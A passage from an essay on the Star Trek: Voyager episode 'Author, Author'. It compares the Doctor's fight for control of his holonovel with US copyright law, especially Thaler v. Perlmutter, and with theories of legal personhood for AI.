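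Mooney describes the miners' situation more accurately than Epsicokhan does. A Brock University wiki page on *Star Trek: Voyager* similarly says that the holograms may be planning an uprising but for now remain property and manual labourers. Whether this is slavery depends on whether the Mark 1s are persons, and the arbitrator said he didn't know whether even the Doctor was one. Still, one miner has played a novel, formed an opinion of it and recommended it to a colleague, which is about as much as most human readers do with a book and should concern whoever runs the mine.

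### One exceptional hologram, or all of them

The Doctor's win is a "first step," as Epsicokhan calls it, only if the next hologram can build on it, and that depends on why he won. In eighteenth-century America, some enslaved people gained their freedom in court by proving that they descended from a free woman, which helped only them and their relatives. In Massachusetts in 1781, Elizabeth Freeman won her freedom after her lawyer argued that slavery was incompatible with the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. That argument applied to every enslaved person in the state, and within a decade slavery there had almost disappeared.

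Janeway makes the narrower kind of case, based on the Doctor's individual qualities. Her witnesses describe his friendships, his ambitions and his disobedience, and the arbitrator finds that he is "no ordinary hologram". The more exceptional they show him to be, the less their testimony helps ordinary holograms. A hologram working in a mine would have to show that he too was exceptional, without a crewmate like Seven of Nine to testify for him and with little chance to become exceptional there. If he wrote a novel, he might get control of it, but he would still have to work in the mine.

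Picard's argument could apply to any android that met Maddox's criteria, and he asked Louvois to consider the androids who would come later. But she named Lieutenant Commander Data in her ruling, and it is unclear how far that ruling extends beyond him.

The question came up a year later in "The Offspring", when Data builds a daughter, Lal, and an admiral tries to take her away for study. Picard refuses and tells the admiral, "You acknowledge their sentience, but ignore their personal liberties and freedom." DeCandido explains that Picard had already won rights for androids and that attitudes were lagging behind the law, as they did after the abolition of slavery in the United States. That may be right, but the admiral's conduct would also make sense if the law protected only Data, and Lal dies before anyone can take the matter to court. In DeCandido's own later novel *Articles of the Federation*,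 a reformed Maddox has to defend another android's right not to be dismantled, which suggests that Data's case had not settled the question for all androids.

*Star Trek: Picard*, which began in 2020, does not settle the legal status of holograms either. In its first season, the Federation has banned androids after a group of android labourers destroyed a shipyard on Mars. It lifts the ban at the end of the season. Holograms stay in use throughout, and DeCandido finds it maddening that the writers treat the two so differently. Christie Golden's novels *Homecoming* and *The Farther Shore* return to holographic rights, with the Doctor as an advocate, but the television writers are free to ignore them.

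## How the episode is used in debates about AI authorship and rights

Most writers who use "Author, Author" to argue about real AI publish on fan sites and popular blogs, and they began only around 2019. Plagiarism Today covered the episode in October 2019 as a follow-up to an article on AI and copyright. Lauren Busser's essay for StarTrek.com, *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright*, appeared in January 2020.

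Busser starts with the "I forced a bot" meme, a series of joke scripts supposedly written by a program that had watched a thousand hours of films. She writes that "copyright for machines is still out of reach", and uses the episode to illustrate what an AI would need to get it. The meme is an odd place to start because, as she admits, it was fake. Her better example is a program that seventeen-year-old Robbie Barrat built in 2017 to write rap from 6,000 Kanye West lyrics. She thought programs could not yet make art at the Doctor's level, but that the legal question was getting closer as they improved. Programs have improved enormously since then, and they still can't hold copyright under American law, so their lack of skill can't have been the main obstacle.

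The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike complicated the episode's sympathetic portrayal of an AI author. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, partly to stop studios from having AI write scripts. Women at Warp's *"Author, Author" and AI in the 2023 Writers' Strike* considers whether this makes the Doctor, an AI demanding an author's rights, the "bad guy". It concludes that the villain is Broht, a businessman who cares more about profit and fame than about his authors, and that the same attitude drove the writers to strike.

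This is fair to Broht, though the episode shows more of his vanity than his greed. But this does less to answer the writers' fears. Nobody in the episode loses a job to the Doctor, but a studio could run hundreds of copies of him, as Starfleet does with the Mark 1s. A screenwriter competing with them would take little comfort in knowing that each copy controlled its own work. Women at Warp also hopes that contracts like the one that ended the strike will make it easier for people to accept artificial artists later. But under that contract AI is not a person and therefore not a writer, which is almost exactly Broht's reasoning. Human writers had good reason to want that clause in 2023, but a future Doctor would have to get it changed to count as a writer.

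Scholars have paid the episode little attention, though some have written about the Doctor for other reasons. Parrent's *Holo-Pursuits* (2017) studies the identity and agency of holograms across two *Star Trek* series, and *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* treats the Doctor and Data as fictional models of a machine conscience. Nicole Pramik named a 2016 philosophy chapter "Photons (and Drones) Be Free" after the Doctor's novel. Its subtitle, as listed on Memory Alpha, suggests that the chapter is about phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, rather than copyright.

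In *Science Fiction and the Law*, Contreras (2022) recommends fifty works to lawyers and policymakers, including "The Measure of a Man" but not "Author, Author". None of the seven works he classes under intellectual property is about an artificial author. The omission proves little by itself, since he capped the list and tried not to repeat themes. But he also reports that legal writing on science fiction refers to *Star Trek* more than to anything else, so disdain for the franchise can't explain the episode's neglect. The episode is a useful illustration, and there is no sign that it has influenced a court or a legislature.

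### The Doctor under American copyright law

An American appeals court has ruled that a machine cannot be an author, and under that ruling the Doctor would lose. The case began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by a program he had built called the Creativity Machine. He named the program as the sole author and himself as the owner, and stated that the machine had created the work autonomously.

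The Copyright Office refused registration under the human authorship requirement, the rule that a protected work must originate with a human being. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, then sued. He lost in a federal district court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit on 18 March 2025.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett based the appeal court's decision on the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act doesn't define "author", so she looked at what its other provisions imply about authors and found seven reasons to think Congress meant human beings. The last column below applies these reasons to the Doctor and is an inference from the series.

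| Millett's reason | What the Act provides | Would the Doctor qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists | Disputed. Broht denies it, and the arbitrator gives him control of one novel |
| Lifespan | Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | Hardly. He doesn't age, and in "Living Witness" a backup of him wakes after 700 years |
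| Heirs | A spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to end a transfer | No. He programmed himself a family in "Real Life", but a court would be unlikely to count them |
| Signature | An owner must sign to transfer a copyright | He can write his name, but it may not bind him |
| Domicile | Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's domicile or nationality | Partly. He lives on *Voyager* but has no settled citizenship |
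| Intention | Joint authors intend to merge their contributions | Apparently. He asks Paris to help revise the novel |
| Machines as tools | Machines have owners, who use and repair them | Disputed. Starfleet installed him as equipment |

The Doctor's case for authorship is strongest on intention. Millett writes that "machines lack minds and do not intend anything", but a judge could hardly say that about the Doctor without hearing evidence, and the arbitrator who did hear evidence was still unsure. The Doctor does differ from human authors in lifespan and heirs, but he lacks property and a binding signature only if the law denies them to him. A court can fairly use those provisions as evidence of what Congress meant in 1976. Using them to argue that Congress should keep the law as it is would be circular, since Congress could change them too.

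Millett also relies on history. The Copyright Office raised the question of computer authorship in 1966 and adopted its rule in 1973, so she infers that Congress accepted the Office's meaning when it passed the Act. In 1978, a commission Congress had set up to study the subject reported that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, was an "inert instrument" that did only what people directed it to do. That description fits the Doctor poorly, because he has disobeyed his captain's orders.

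The Doctor would still lose even if he satisfied all seven provisions. Millett says that none of them is a necessary condition by itself, and that an author need not have children, for example. She uses them together as evidence for the one condition she thinks is necessary, which is being human. Taken literally, her holding would also exclude Tuvok, a Vulcan with a wife, four children, a home and a signature. She was obviously not thinking about Vulcans, but her reasons separate people from machines much better than they separate humans from other kinds of people.

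In an American court today, Broht would probably win. A work that a machine created alone has no copyright, so neither the Doctor nor Starfleet could use copyright to stop him from publishing the draft. The revised edition might have some protection, though not for the Doctor. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that copyright covers the original expression a human adds to a work, even if AI generated the rest. If Paris rewrote a scene, he could claim copyright in what he wrote. Neelix, who only suggested disguising the characters, could probably claim nothing, because the Office does not think that prompts alone give a person enough control over what current AI systems produce.

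### Wives and employers

The arbitrator separated an artist's rights from personhood. American law has also separated things that usually go together, and Millett discusses two examples.

In the nineteenth century, a married woman could not own a copyright under coverture, but copyright still covered the books she wrote. Millett cites an 1892 case about copying from a book by Mary Virginia Terhune, in which the Supreme Court recognised her as the author although she was married and so could not own property.

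The example of wives under coverture supports half of the arbitrator's decision. Courts treated wives as authors even though the law denied them some legal capacities, and the arbitrator similarly called the Doctor an artist without first settling which legal capacities he had. But the arbitrator also gave the Doctor control of his novel, and coverture denied wives that control over their work. An arbitrator who followed the precedent closely might have recognized the Doctor as an artist but awarded the rights to Starfleet.

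Coverture did not help Thaler, because nobody doubted that wives were human. It does count against Millett's first reason, that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author under the statute. She reconciles the two by limiting her argument to the present Act and reading its provisions as a whole, which is reasonable but makes property a weaker reason than it first appears.

Companies are a harder case for Millett. When an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author" under the Copyright Act, so a film studio can legally be an author. Thaler argued from this that authors need not be human. Millett replies that the word "considered" is crucial. In her reading, a human creates the work and the law instantly transfers the author's position to the employer. She argues that if Congress had meant that employers really were authors, it would have written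 that they "are" the author.

Emory Law's 2026 commentary *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* calls this "a minor linguistic wrinkle". It objects that Millett relies partly on the Act's rules on duration, termination and transfer to show that authors must be human, but the Act has special versions of those rules for corporate authors. The objection is a good one, because a company has no lifespan either. Congress gave its works a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, and could write a similar rule for holograms.

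Emory Law still agrees with the result and defends it better than Millett does. Congress can make one exception without having to make another, and the exception for employers has its own justification. Nobody could manage the rights in a film if everyone who worked on it owned a share, and before AI, humans had always created the works that companies owned.

Congress extended the word "author" to employers who did not write the work, whereas the arbitrator extended "artist" to the Doctor because he wrote the novel himself. Starfleet could use the employer rule against him by claiming the novel as the work of its employee. Thaler made a similar claim to the Creativity Machine's output, and Millett answered that a human must create a work before an employer can claim it. The Doctor could also argue that nobody had hired him to write fiction.

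### Data in the opinion

Thaler also argued that denying copyright to machines would discourage creative work. Millett replies that machines don't respond to economic incentives, and that people can still claim copyright in what they make with AI's help. She then concedes that someone might one day build a creative machine that does respond to incentives, and gives Data as an example of such an advanced machine. He "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry", she writes, but his intelligence is comparable to a human being's. She cites the 1992 episode in which he recites an ode to his cat. She doesn't mention his own legal hearing, or the Doctor, whose case was much closer to the one before her.

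The remark is a joke and does not affect the decision, but she follows it with the serious point that there will be "time enough" for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines when they arrive. She points out that Congress directed the expansion of copyright to photographs, recordings and software. She also declines to rule on the Copyright Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires human authors. This leaves Congress free to amend the Act, though the Office has advised against it.

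The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. The justices gave no reasons, and refusing to hear a case doesn't decide who was right, so Bomboy (2026) goes too far in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* by writing that they agreed with the court below.

The arbitrator also expected someone else to settle the larger question later, but he first changed the definition of an artist, which Millett would call a job for Congress. Waiting was easier for her because nothing in Thaler's case suggested that the Creativity Machine cared who owned its picture. If the arbitrator had waited, the Doctor would have lost control of his book.

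Motoarcă's position in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art* is closer to the arbitrator's. He argues that, under the Constitution and the courts' own account of authorship, if anyone is entitled to the copyright in an AI's work, it is the AI and not its programmer. But he also argues that, as a matter of policy, such works should stay in the public domain for now. The arbitrator finds that the Doctor is an artist and gives him control of his work, without considering whether the public would be better off if artificial authors had that control.

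### Two kinds of personhood

Janeway wanted the Doctor to have personhood as well as an author's rights. Legal writers on AI now divide personhood into two parts.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional from non-fictional legal persons. A company is a fictional person, meaning that people made it, not that it is imaginary. The law creates it to organise people's rights and liabilities, and can abolish it. A human being is a non-fictional person, whom the law recognises but does not create, and whose rights rest on facts about human nature, such as dignity. Some countries have made rivers legal persons, but on this view the person is an organisation of humans with duties concerning the river, since no parliament can abolish the river itself by law.

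*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly distinguishes two reasons for granting personhood. The instrumental reason is that it simplifies responsibility and commerce, and the inherent reason is that a being has moral worth and is an end in itself. James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, gave the instrumental reason in a speech described in Rainie's *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront* (2025), saying that people give companies rights "not because we empathize with them, but because it's convenient". When Boyle began his book on AI personhood, he assumed that AI would have to receive personhood on moral grounds, and GeekWire offers Data's hearing as a fictional example.

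Janeway was asking for recognition. She told the arbitrator that the Doctor was as real as anyone of flesh and blood, and if that is true, it was true before the hearing. The ruling looks more like the creation of a fictional person, the method the law uses for companies. The arbitrator says he doesn't know what the Doctor is, but gives him a new status by extending a definition, and a later arbitrator could presumably take it away. He doesn't do this for convenience, since Broht's business would have been simpler if the Doctor had no rights, and the Doctor has no shareholders whose interests those rights could serve. He protects the Doctor for the Doctor's own sake, as the law protects a human being, because of the traits the Doctor appears to have.

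Alexander and colleagues would have reason to object, because they hold that the two kinds of person are mutually exclusive. They also fear that the law will become incoherent if courts keep treating AI systems as objects while the systems behave increasingly like subjects. They quote a New York judge who wrote in a 2015 case about chimpanzees that there is no "in-between" position of personhood. Kurki's bundle theory allows for such a position, but an exception for a single hologram is the kind of ad hoc decision that worries Alexander and colleagues.

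The choice between the two kinds matters most for the miners. The United Nations uses the term "legal identity" for the registration of individual people, and Alexander and colleagues treat it as recognition of a non-fictional person. In most countries, legal identity automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery, so a Mark 1 that had it could refuse to mine.

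### Where the analogy fails

Thaler's case is a poor parallel to the Doctor's. Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author but claimed the copyright for himself, so even a complete victory would not have produced the first program to hold a copyright, which Busser looked forward to. The Doctor asks for control of his novel himself and can explain why he wants the draft back. The equivalent of Thaler's claim would be Zimmerman or Starfleet coming to the hearing to claim the novel.

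People are also the ones raising the question of authorship in the current dispute over credit in mathematics. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026, in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?", that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. According to the article, OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

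Women at Warp compares the Doctor's memories to the texts that companies use to train programs like ChatGPT. But his memories are of things that happened to him, whereas a language model learns mainly from other people's writing. Many of those people object that nobody asked their permission. Nobody in the episode makes that objection; the crew complain that the Doctor has insulted them, not that he has copied their writing. Women at Warp's comparison to deepfakes, which exploit a person's likeness, fits the crew's complaint better.

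The Doctor, too, drew partly on other people's work. His programmers gave him medical knowledge from earlier physicians, and Women at Warp suggests that he took Marseilles's adultery from other stories, as a human beginner might. But he could still say "I write what I know" and mean his own life on *Voyager*, whereas Barrat's rap program had only Kanye West's lyrics to draw on.

An audience member asked Boyle what would persuade him that an AI had crossed the line. According to Rainie, Boyle offered three possibilities. An AI might learn as a child does, by falling over chairs as well as reading about them. It might have an idea that transforms a field and goes beyond earlier human knowledge. Or it might show moral concern for its own kind.

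The Doctor has learned a lot by living among people in a solid body, and he wrote his novel, *Photons Be Free*, to help the other Mark 1s, whom he calls his brothers. The novel's nine-minute introduction is his only possible innovation in the holonovel form. A program with no concern for other programs could write a better book, so his concern for the other Mark 1s was probably stronger evidence for his case than the novel. In the ruling, the arbitrator mentions his creativity but not the other Mark 1s.
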